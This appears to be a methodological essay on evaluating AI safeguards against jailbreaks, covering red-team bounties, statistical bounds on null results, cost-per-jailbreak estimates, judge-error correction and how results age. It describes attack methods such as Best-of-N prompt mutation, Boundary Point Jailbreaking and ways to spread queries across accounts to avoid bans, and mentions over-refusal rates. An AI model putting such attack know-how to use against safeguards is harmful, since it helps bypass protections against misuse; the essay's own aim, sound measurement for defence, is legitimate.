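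Eligibility rules affect who takes part in a red team, but their effect on what participants find is unknown. Anthropic selected participants partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible for tests involving nerve agents, but this excluded the people the safeguards are supposed to stop. Nobody has shown that those people know better techniques than the participants. Confidentiality terms may also discourage researchers who want to publish, but these tests include no count of how many stayed away for that reason.

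The most worrying possibility is that competitors keep their best techniques for themselves. Let $B$ be the prize, $q$ the chance that the organiser accepts a report and pays, and $V$ what the technique is worth to its finder if it stays secret. Somebody who cares only about money will report it when

$$qB > V.$$

A technique that works on many companies' models has a high $V$, and its finder loses much of that value once developers know about it. A bounty smaller than that loss would therefore collect the weaker techniques and miss the strong ones. Those would remain in $R$, the set of attacks within a real adversary's reach, but never enter $T$, the set that testers tried.

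This argument is plausible but conjectural. None of the studies described here documents a competitor holding a technique back, and one who did so would leave no trace in the results. Competitors also have reasons to report early. Somebody else may find the same technique and claim the prize, and many red-teamers want recognition, which Anthropic offered by publishing the names of the demonstration's winners. The universal jailbreaks that outside experts found for the two-stage system show that the bounty missed something, but the cause could have been differences in skill, tools or time as easily as secrecy.

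### Running a test that can teach something

Telling red-teamers about the defence takes little effort, and it rules out ignorance of the defence as an explanation if they fail to break it. Sharma and colleagues described the architecture to their participants. Nasr and colleagues advise giving red-teamers full details, but they didn't tell the participants in their competition that any defences might be in place. Their conclusion still holds because the participants broke every defence. If the participants had failed, nobody could have told whether the defences were strong or the participants hadn't known what they were facing.

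Paying for partial progress shows organisers how close people came. If a bounty pays only for complete success, a participant who can answer seven questions out of eight has no reason to report it. The choice of questions also matters, because a single unusually difficult one can prevent anyone from answering the whole set. In the original bounty, the hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. Sharma and colleagues recommend using questions that a real attacker would need answered. Cunningham and colleagues also gave participants practice questions with the grading criteria, which improved the reports.

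Organisers should record effort during the test, because people remember their hours badly. Anthropic estimated hours from its logs by counting the short blocks of time in which each person was active. It also excluded anyone whose requests the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less from its query counts, because some people seemed to be using the free access for other purposes. Including their queries would have overstated the amount of red teaming.

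A test can total thousands of hours even if each participant spends little time on it. The original bounty's 4,720 hours average about 26 per active participant, and the demonstration's 3,700 hours average about 11. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks in the oldest design reported spending 27 hours on average, and the one against the exchange classifier took 100. Effort is rarely spread evenly, and a few participants may well have worked for weeks, so organisers should publish how many people passed 10, 30 and 100 hours. They should also keep the test open long enough for someone to reach 100 hours, which is two and a half weeks of full-time work.

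## Putting a number on a failure to break in

When a long test ends without a successful attack, the developer wants to know how much evidence of safety that failure provides. There is a clear statistical answer when the tester draws attacks at random from a fixed pool.

### What a thousand failures rule out

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 candidate attacks and none of them works. Let $p$ be the share of working attacks in the pool. If $p$ were 1%, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 0.004%, so 1% is hard to believe. The largest value of $p$ that would still produce this result 5% of the time comes from

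$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad p\approx 0.3\%.$$

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. A tester who always calculates the limit this way will get a value below the true one at most one time in 20. For $n$ failures, the limit is approximately $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A random searcher needs $1/p$ candidates on average to find one that works, so if $p$ is at most 0.3%, the average is at least about 330. At an invented price of $10 per candidate, that comes to about $3,300, a third of the $10,000 the tester spent. The ratio is the same for any random search that finds nothing, so a developer who wants to claim that a jailbreak costs a random searcher at least $1 million on average has to spend about $3 million on a random search without finding one.

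A lucky searcher can spend much less than the average. If a searcher needs 330 candidates on average, he still has about a 14% chance of finding a working attack among the first 50, which cost $500.

The calculation also requires independent draws. One person's queries are not independent, because the hundredth builds on the previous 99, so $n$ must count people. If all five teenagers on the museum's first team fail, $n$ is five and the upper limit is 45%, meaning that nearly half of all similar teenagers might succeed in the same six hours. About 183 active participants in Anthropic's original bounty found no universal jailbreak, which gives an upper limit of about 1.6% of similar people. Counting their queries instead would give a far smaller but meaningless number.

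### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard did use a random search, with 1,000 combinations of known techniques, so its results suit this kind of calculation. Timm and colleagues put the average cost of a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They divided their spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks they found, which was 63 for Grok and 18 for Gemini. This implies total spending of roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

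An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to be sure that it works reliably. In an appendix, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding the first one. Their imagined attacker takes candidates in random order and tries each on 8 requests. If it works on at least half, he goes on to 103 requests in total, and he stops at the first candidate that works on at least 75% of those. (A sample of 103 is large enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one fairly reliably.) The expected cost is

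$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\times\,\bigl[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\bigr]\,\times\,\frac{N}{\sum_v w_v}\,\times\,F.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of a query and $\bar s$ is the average chance that a candidate passes the first screen, so the bracket gives the number of queries per candidate. If one candidate in ten passes, the attacker needs 17.5 queries per candidate instead of 103. $N$ is the number of candidates and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both stages, so the fraction gives the number of candidates the attacker tries for each success. Timm and colleagues lower $w_v$ for candidates that only just reach the required success rate.

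The last factor, $F$, corrects for redundancy. Ten successful jailbreaks may be ten versions of one idea. For each pair of candidates $u$ and $v$, Timm and colleagues calculate an overlap $\rho_{uv}$, the number of components the two share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring any component that every candidate has. Then

$$F=\frac{\sum_{u,v}w_u\,w_v\,\rho_{uv}}{\sum_v w_v^2}.$$

$F$ is 1 for ten equally good jailbreaks with nothing in common. If all ten are identical, $F$ is 10 and the estimated cost is ten times higher.

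This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws at random from a pool with 63 working jailbreaks in 1,000 will need about 16 draws on average, whether or not the 63 resemble each other. Their similarity matters if the attacker uses a different pool, which may not contain the idea they share, or if the developer blocks that idea. The correction sensibly guards against relying too much on one pool, but it overstates the expected effort of searching that pool.

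| Estimate | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spending per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | None found |
| First reliable jailbreak, with the 8-request screen | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 | Over $14,200 |
| First reliable jailbreak, without the screen | $719 to $954 | $1,900 to $6,200 | Over $14,200 |

The ranges in the last two rows cover four of the five domains. In biology, where the random search found nothing, the estimate for all four models is "over $14,200".

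The dollar amounts depend heavily on how the attacker searches. When Timm and colleagues varied the size of the screen, the median cost across domains ranged from $122 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Grok was cheaper to break at every setting. They seem right to say that the figures assume an attacker with their tools and should be used for comparison, not as absolute prices.

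### What the $14,200 means

If no candidate works, the sum of the $w_v$ is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace the sum with 3, again using the rule of three, and get $14,200. They say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That claim is too strong even for an attacker who searches at random, because the calculation bounds the average cost and a lucky attacker could spend less.

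The figure is also the same for every unbroken combination of model and domain, with or without the screen. Under the formula it should vary, because companies charge different prices and the screen saves queries. Timm and colleagues don't explain why it doesn't. Grok 4.5 in biology therefore has the same minimum as Claude Fable 5 in cyber, and a reader can't tell from the figure which has the better safeguards, because it mostly reflects the size of the search.

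Most importantly, the bound holds only for someone who searches this way. FAR.AI's own expert, using the same components, needed only about 1.3 candidates per universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 and 2.2 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. AISI's testers, who adapted their attacks and had inside information, often found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, ten hours of work would cost $2,000, a seventh of the supposed minimum.

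FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026), leaves out these conditions and gives the cost of finding a jailbreak on the two unbroken models as "above $14,200 and rising". The hundredfold gap in its title comes from comparing that bound with the $58 average, which Timm and colleagues calculated differently. Calculating both figures by the appendix's method gives a gap of at least 70-fold to 140-fold between Grok 4.5 and the unbroken models, depending on the domain. That is still a very large difference for an attacker who searches at random.

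### Hours, queries and money

Other measures of effort have the same weakness, because they all depend on what the tester already knew about attacks.

| Measure | What the tester counts | Why prior knowledge matters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours | Working time until a jailbreak succeeds | The clock leaves out the years in which the expert learned the techniques |
| Queries | Messages sent to the target | Somebody with an attack that works on a similar model may need only a handful |
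| Money | Fees, wages and tools | A person who already owns the tools, or a finished jailbreak, doesn't pay for them again |
| Success within $k$ attempts | Share of goals reached at least once in $k$ tries | The rate depends on which attacks the tester tries |

The best unit for measuring attack effort depends on what limits the attacker. An automated search may send thousands of queries with little human work, so counting the attacker's hours would make the attack look easy. On a service that bans accounts quickly, the main limit is the number of queries the attacker can send.

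A similar calculation to the one for candidates works for hours. If a team finds jailbreaks at a steady rate and has found none in $H$ hours, the upper limit on the rate is about $3/H$ per hour. Nobody got answers to all eight questions from Anthropic's production system in an estimated 1,736 hours of trying, so at a steady rate the average time to find such an attack would be at least about 580 hours. But the rate isn't steady, because people learn as they go and differ in skill. If an attack takes one good person 30 hours of continuous work, 1,736 beginners with an hour each are unlikely to find it.

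The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed a rougher measure. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* describes a draft that grades how easy a jailbreak is to discover and to deploy, each from 0 to 3. These grades rank jailbreaks without measuring the distance between them, so a 2 doesn't mean twice as easy as a 1. They also apply only to jailbreaks that somebody has found, so they can't be used to put a number on a failure to find one.

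### How success grows with more attempts

In 2024, John Hughes and colleagues described Best-of-N jailbreaking, which randomly changes the prompt on each try until one version succeeds. They showed that an attacker could succeed through persistence, without ingenuity. Later studies have examined more closely how fast the success rate rises with repeated tries.

If each request $i$ has its own chance $p_i$ of getting through on a single try, the expected share that gets through at least once in $k$ tries is

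$$\text{ASR}(k)=1-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(1-p_i)^k,$$

where $m$ is the number of requests. The average of the $p_i$ isn't enough to predict this. Take two models that each comply 10% of the time on a single try. If the first has a 10% chance of complying with any request, then after 50 tries an attacker has got answers to more than 99% of them. If the second always answers one request in ten and never answers the others, he is still at 10%.

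Real systems fall in between. The prompt-injection success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned earlier were 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, the later rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Some cases were evidently much harder than others, so a tester who extrapolated from the first attempt alone would have badly overstated the success rate at a hundred attempts.

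Chouldechova and colleagues found the opposite danger when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's answers. The success rate on one try stayed near 20% in almost all settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose as the answers became more random, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one. A developer who measured only single tries would have missed this increase. They also recommend that anyone who reports a new jailbreak's success rate over many tries show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

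Some evaluators now fix the number of attempts in advance. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. These rates are easier to compare than rates with no stated limit, but they still depend on which attacks the tester uses. Gray Swan (2026) says it uses a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers to identify new techniques. A tester with a weaker set of attacks would probably report lower rates for the same models.

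### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

All these numbers also depend on whoever decides that an attack has succeeded. If the tester knows how often an automated judge errs, the formula given earlier for the expected success rate can be turned round. Let $A$ be the measured rate. The corrected rate is

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{A-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges.

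Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and compared the labels with their automated judge's verdicts. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so its TPR is 76.4%. For a measured success rate of 10%,

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{0.10-0.023}{0.764-0.023}\approx 0.104.$$

The corrected rate is 10.4%, almost the same as the measured 10%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Out of 1,000 responses with 104 real successes, the judge would correctly flag about 79 and wrongly flag about 21 others, for a total of 100.

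The corrected figure is less exact than it looks. Timm and colleagues give 95% intervals of 1.1% to 4.4% for the first error rate and 18.7% to 29.3% for the second. Depending on where the true error rates fall within those intervals, the corrected rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor. If TPR and FPR differ by only ten percentage points, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

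A bigger problem is how Timm and colleagues chose the 600 responses. They took 400 from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the older Grok 4.3, balanced between responses the judge had flagged as successes and responses it had not. In a normal run with a measured rate of 10%, nine in ten responses would be unflagged. The sample therefore contains too few unflagged responses, the only ones that can be missed jailbreaks, so the 23.6% is probably too low for such a run.

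The error could be large. Of the 206 unflagged responses among those 400, 58 were real jailbreaks, or about 28%. Of the 194 flagged ones, 188 were real, or about 97%. If the same proportions held in a run where the judge flagged 10%, the true success rate would be

$$0.10\times 0.97+0.90\times 0.28\approx 0.35.$$

The judge would then have missed almost three-quarters of the jailbreaks. The 35% isn't reliable either, because both models were easy to break and the proportions would differ on a stronger model. In a separate random sample of 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the reviewers ultimately found no real jailbreaks.

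The sample contained no real jailbreaks of the best-defended models, so we cannot tell how often the judge would recognise one. Timm and colleagues report that the judge's errors did not affect the comparison between models, but they could check this for missed jailbreaks only on Gemini and Grok.

Missed successes also make it harder for an attack to count as universal. At the overall error rates, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach a measured 75%. One that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% on average and would not count as universal. Errors may be rarer for some attacks than for others, so the effect could be smaller. Still, "no universal jailbreak" would be more informative if the testers also reported the highest rate that any attack reached.

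Human labels can also be wrong. After the first round of labelling, reviewers rechecked the 84 responses on which the judge and the labellers disagreed, which lowered the error rates from 2.9% and 28.5%. Nobody rechecked the responses on which they agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain. The best remedy is to label a random sample of responses from each model and each kind of attack, with larger samples where successful attacks are rare.

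### When two rates are comparable

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of two rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities that are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They liken a failure of the first condition to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

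For attacks, the first condition requires the same definition of success, the same kinds of harmful request, and the same rules about access and number of tries. Some of the requests used in tests are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a widely cited set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt in ten, so a high success rate in that category is weak evidence about a model's safety.

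The system has to be the same too, including its settings. Cisco found that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode turned on. Changing the attack can also change how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the 15 models on single prompts, but according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest over several turns, at about 8%.

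A judge can be biased towards one model even when the prompts and settings are identical. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two kinds of judge often misclassified a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful. They want researchers to report a judge's error rates separately for each model and each attack method.

Published studies seldom meet these conditions. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety but did not pool their results, because the methods differed too much. They recommend that testers fix the number of attempts before starting. They also cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Comparing two models within one study is usually safer than comparing a model's results from different studies.

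### From effort to risk

A developer ultimately wants to know how much harm the safeguards prevent, and a figure in hours doesn't measure that. Clymer and colleagues propose estimating this through a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated level.

Their red team works through a set of harmful requests that represent one route to serious harm. For each member, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards, adds the time that bans would have cost, and combines the results into one curve. Let $E(r)$ be the time it takes to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, and $Q$ the number of requests that a novice would make per hour if the model had no safeguards. If $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$ is the chance of causing the harm after $t$ hours with an unguarded model, and $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ the chance with a guarded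 one, then

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right)=p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In other words, the guarded model gives the same help, only later. To get the expected annual damage, the developer multiplies the number of attempts per year, $a$, by the damage per success, $D$, and by the average chance of success, given how long attackers are willing to keep trying:

$$R=aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

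where $f(t)$ describes how attackers' patience varies. Subtracting the damage that the same people would do without the model leaves the model's own contribution.

Suppose ten people a year attempt something terrible, and each needs 50 answers from a model. With an unguarded model, getting and using those answers takes 100 hours and gives each person a 10% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is one a year. Now suppose that, based on the red team's curve, evading the safeguards for 50 requests takes another 300 hours. If eight of the ten people would give up before 400 hours, two remain, and the expected number of successes falls to 0.2 a year.

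All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real developer would have to ask experts for several of them. Clymer and colleagues call their own model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

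The weakest assumption is that real attackers will need at least as much time as the red team did. Clymer and colleagues support it by choosing red-teamers who are more competent than individual novices and have no stake in the company. But a novice can copy a jailbreak from someone more skilled than anyone on the red team. In the example, copying one would cut the 300 hours to almost nothing and bring the expected number of successes back to one a year.

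Clymer and colleagues plan for this. Their red team keeps looking for jailbreaks after release, and the developer responds within a month if the estimated risk is heading above the limit. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, because attackers needed time to use it. They acknowledge that a month would be too slow for harms that someone could cause in a few days. The plan also depends on the developer finding out about the jailbreak, which may not happen if a small group keeps it private.

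## How a result ages as attacks become known

Once a jailbreak is public, developers try to block it, so a later test with the same prompts will probably show a lower attack success rate, even if a reworded version would still work. Attackers also learn it, so a null result from before publication covers less of what they can now do.

In the notation used earlier, a test on day 0 measures the best attack in $T$ against that day's defence, $D_0$. Somebody who reads the result on day 1 wants to know

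$$\max_{a\in R_1} s_{D_1}(a),$$

where $R_1$ contains the attacks now within reach and $D_1$ is the defence now in use. A patch changes $D$ and a publication changes $R$.

### January and February 2026

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues published the null result described earlier for Anthropic's production classifiers. On 17 February, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs to know only whether the target blocked each attempt. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) gives results against two companies' biological misuse safeguards.

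| | Anthropic's classifiers on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OpenAI's input classifier on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Version attacked | 27 November 2025 | 6–7 November 2025 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 tries, averaged over questions | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average score with the attack and basic re-prompting | 68% | Not given |
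| Queries needed to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |

These percentages are marks for specific technical details, not attack success rates. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so the average over all attempts is lower. AISI used different questions for the two companies, so the table doesn't show whose classifier is better. But the attacks worked on questions not used in the search, and Anthropic confirmed that the attack on its classifiers would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak.

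The companies had exempted AISI's accounts from bans. Without this exemption, an attacker would use up 3,300 accounts if the service blocked half of the attack's 660,000 queries and banned each account after 100 blocked requests. The attack also targeted only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, AISI added a simple jailbreak that a person had found.

The February attack does not refute the January result, because AISI attacked the classifiers that were in use in November, and Davies and colleagues report no test of the production system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that classifiers that use the model's internal activity, as that system's partly do, may resist the attack better, though Anthropic is assessing its own product. The January result still shows what those red-teamers failed to do, but it became weaker evidence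 about what a well-equipped attacker could do, because an automated method had now beaten a related system.

The order of publication also does not show who already knew about the attack. Davies and colleagues told both companies about it by early January, at least six weeks before publishing. Anthropic may have known about the attack when it published its null result, but its readers could not have known.

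Both companies reproduced the attack with AISI and developed countermeasures. The published paper omits some details of the algorithm, the code, and the attack texts that worked on the commercial systems. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack even with AISI's help. The paper therefore helped skilled teams more than novices. It also made older estimates of the effort an attack takes less reliable, because AISI spent months on research before it could run a $330 attack, and the next team can skip at least part of that research.

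CNAS goes further and claims that Boundary Point Jailbreaking began a new era of easier jailbreak discovery. It cites AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 in April and a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which AISI developed within hours for single-turn conversations and extended to agentic tasks within days. But CNAS gives no evidence that AISI used the technique in either case. AISI had already broken every system it had tested by December 2025, so its experienced testers might have been just as fast without it.

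### Do patches stop variants?

AISI considers its attack a general method that developers can't simply patch. Many other jailbreaks are easier to block. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer can block a kind of attack after seeing only one successful example of it. They used six kinds of attack on three models, each with an input filter. For each kind, a language model made up to 1,000 attempts to write more prompts in the style of the example, and Peng and colleagues retrained the filter on the results.

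The attack success rate fell by 99.6% on new prompts of the same kinds, and by 93.6% on variants that the filter had not seen, such as messages in a different cipher. Without the additional prompts, attacks on the retrained filter succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over both sets, compared with about 1.3% with them. Another kind of patch, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, worked well on the same attacks but lost much more of its effect on the variants than the retrained filter did.

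These results are encouraging, but Peng and colleagues chose the variants themselves, and nobody searched for weaknesses in the retrained filter. They warn that attackers who know about the technique may be able to design attacks that evade it. They add that patching comes too late if a single answer can cause great harm.

More recent defences also generalise well in their designers' tests. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. It rejected an average of 96.4% of attacks after training on harmful requests without jailbreaks, and 96.6% after training on three kinds of attack. Its over-refusal rate was about 10% in both cases.

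In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a small defence model that looks up similar attacks in a memory, so a developer can add a new attack to the memory without retraining the model. They report that it stopped 98.83% of unseen attacks. But they used the same model, Qwen3Guard, to reward the defence during training and to judge it afterwards, so the defence may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked nearly perfect in their designers' tests.

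### Old jailbreaks on newer models

Another way to study patching is to run the same attacks on successive versions of a model. *Do Anything Now* (2023) reports this test on three versions of GPT-3.5, using jailbreaks from online communities. Most worked about equally well on the March and June 2023 versions but stopped working on the November version. The November version also refused harmless questions, such as the sum of 1 and 1, when the researchers put them inside the old jailbreaks, so it had probably learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves. Three jailbreaks from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

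*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated its attacks every two weeks. On GPT-3.5, every attack except PAIR, which writes new prompts for its target, became less effective around 16 February. A tester who had only the fixed prompts would have seen the model's defenses improve and missed the attack that kept working.

Newer versions of a model aren't always safer. *Robustness Over Time* (2023) reports tests in which the November version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the version that followed it.

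In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied 11 published attack methods to 60 harmful questions and tried the resulting 660 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to better safety training. Attacks also had low success rates on some smaller models, but this was because the models couldn't follow the complicated instructions in the attacks, not because they had better safeguards.

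A stricter judge can also make models look safer than before. Huang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer fully met the original harmful request, and several methods had much lower success rates than their inventors had reported. Anyone who compared the new rates with the published ones could wrongly attribute the drop to a patch instead of the stricter grading.

### Published attacks in the training data

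Developers may also train on published attacks without intending to patch them, since papers and forums end up in training data. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of this in ten publicly available filters. The best overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, correctly classified 91.0% of public prompts but only 33.8% of the prompts Young wrote for the study.

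Young suspects that the public prompts were in the training data, but the 57-point gap doesn't prove it. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research tasks, which may simply be harder to recognise. Testing new prompts in the same style as the public ones would have distinguished between these explanations. The new set also had only 145 prompts, although sampling error alone can't explain so large a gap. Another filter, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had a gap of 6.5 points. A small gap is a good sign only if the filter also does well on both sets, and this one sometimes wrote harmful content instead of blocking the request.

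*GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a widely used detector, got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data. On 200 prompts that none of the detectors had seen, protectai-v2 did worse than GuardNet's own detector, which ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Transfer between models

A jailbreak published for one model can also make another model's results out of date. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this to similarities in how models represent text internally. But Zhang, Li and colleagues note that prompts optimised against one model often exploit its particular weaknesses and fail on others.

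Techniques tend to transfer better than exact prompts. Timm and colleagues found that some of their jailbreak components worked across models and domains, while the effect of others varied. Boundary Point Jailbreaking worked against both Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems, but AISI ran a separate search for each. If a tester pastes a competitor's published jailbreak into her own model and it fails, she has learned only that this text doesn't work there. To test the technique, she has to rebuild it for her model. CNAS similarly recommends that US agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants and test them on models from across the industry.

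### How to retest

A tester can keep results comparable over time if she prepares for the next test while running the first.

1. Record the date, the model version, the safeguard version, and the full list of attacks, with the date each became public. Most collections of jailbreaks lack such dates, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which makes it hard to test a filter on attacks newer than its training data. Record the judge, the number of tries and the model's settings too, since *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports that resistance can change with the state in which a model operates.
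2. Write at least two versions of each attack and test both. Give one to the developer and keep the other unpublished for later comparison. Agree with the developer that nobody will train on the unpublished versions, which will be in its logs.
3. Retest after every change to the model or its safeguards, and whenever a new class of attack appears, even if the system hasn't changed. Developers don't always announce changes, so rerun a small fixed set every couple of weeks. A sudden rise or fall is a reason to run the full test.
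4. After a patch, test the old wording, the unpublished versions and newly written variants. Then let somebody who knows about the patch try to get around it.
5. Repeat each attempt several times. In the transferability study, researchers scored ten answers to each prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. One answer per prompt could make an unchanged model look better or worse.

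Suppose the museum runs its treasure hunt every school holiday. At Easter, a tester tries ten prompts on each of the twenty riddles, and 80 of the 200 attempts (40%) reveal an answer. The developer then updates the filter. Before the summer hunt, the tester runs the same prompts again, and four attempts (2%) succeed. The museum's director wants to announce that the chatbot is now 20 times safer.

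The tester then tries rewritten versions of the ten prompts, which use the same tricks in different words, and 62 of the 200 attempts (31%) succeed. A child who copies an Easter prompt will now almost always fail, but one who rewrites it still has a good chance of succeeding.

The 31% alone doesn't measure how much the patch helped against the rewritten prompts, because their success rate at Easter could have been above or below 40%. If it was 60%, the patch cut it by about half, and if it was 31%, the patch did nothing. The tester wrote and tested both versions at Easter but gave the developer only one, so the rewritten prompts' earlier rate is available for comparison.

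| Prompts | Easter | Summer | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version given to the developer | 40% | 2% | 95% |
| Version kept back | 36% | 31% | 14% |

The corresponding falls in Peng and colleagues' study were 99.6% and 93.6%, so the museum's patch carried over far less well. Even the drop from 36% to 31% may be due to chance. If the 200 attempts in each test were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.7 percentage points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the attempts share only ten prompts.

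The museum should publish both summer rates with the date and the filter version. If it has room for only one, it should choose the 31%, because the attacker in its threat model is a teenager who wants a stuffed walrus and can reword a sentence. In August, a visitor posts a video of a trick the tester has never tried. Even though the filter hasn't changed since the summer test, the tester needs to run the new trick on all twenty riddles before the museum quotes either rate again.

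## Weighing evidence that outsiders cannot check

A developer might announce that skilled people attacked its model for a thousand hours without finding a universal jailbreak. A week later, a stranger might say that he has one but can't show it because it would help criminals. Both have a good reason to keep the details private, but someone who was mistaken or lying could give the same reason.

How much a claim should change a reader's mind depends on how much likelier people are to make it when it is true than when it is false:

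$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{false})}.$$

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 0.25) that a stranger has a working jailbreak, and that people who have one are three times as likely to announce one as people who don't. The stranger's announcement raises the odds to 0.75, or a 43% chance. If the stranger then passes an independent test that real jailbreaks pass 95% of the time and false ones 1% of the time, the odds rise to about 71, or a 99% chance. These numbers are invented, but in general most of the evidence has to come from checking the claim, because announcing a jailbreak takes almost no effort.

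### Ways to check a private claim

The best check is for a trusted third party to repeat the test. Someone who claims to have found a jailbreak can give it to a government institute, which tries it on harmful requests that the finder hasn't seen. If a red team reports that it found no successful attack, a second team can attack the same version of the system with the same access. A second failure adds the most evidence when the two teams know different attacks.

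A null result is also more convincing if the testers show that their attack works on at least one target. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 reports such a check, using an automated attacker that could spend 400 turns on a short cyber task and go back whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attacker got Claude Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57% and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Because the attacker often succeeded against the Opus models, Fable 5's low figure is some evidence that its safeguards work, at least against that attacker.

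Transcripts with the dangerous parts redacted are weaker evidence. They are easy to forge, and a genuine one may show the only success in hundreds of attempts. With Fable 5, readers also can't be sure which model wrote the answer, because Anthropic sends requests flagged by its classifiers to Opus 4.8. Anthropic keeps Fable 5's traffic for 30 days, so it can look up a disputed conversation, but outsiders have to trust what it reports.

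A cryptographic commitment proves that somebody had a document by a certain date. The finder writes down the technique and its results as a document $m$, adds a long random string $r$, and publishes

$$h=H(m\,\|\,r),$$

where $H$ is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Nobody can work back from $h$ to the document, and the finder can't produce a different document with the same fingerprint. When he later publishes $m$ and $r$, anyone can recompute $h$ and see that they match. Without $r$, an outsider could guess a short prompt and check the guess against the fingerprint.

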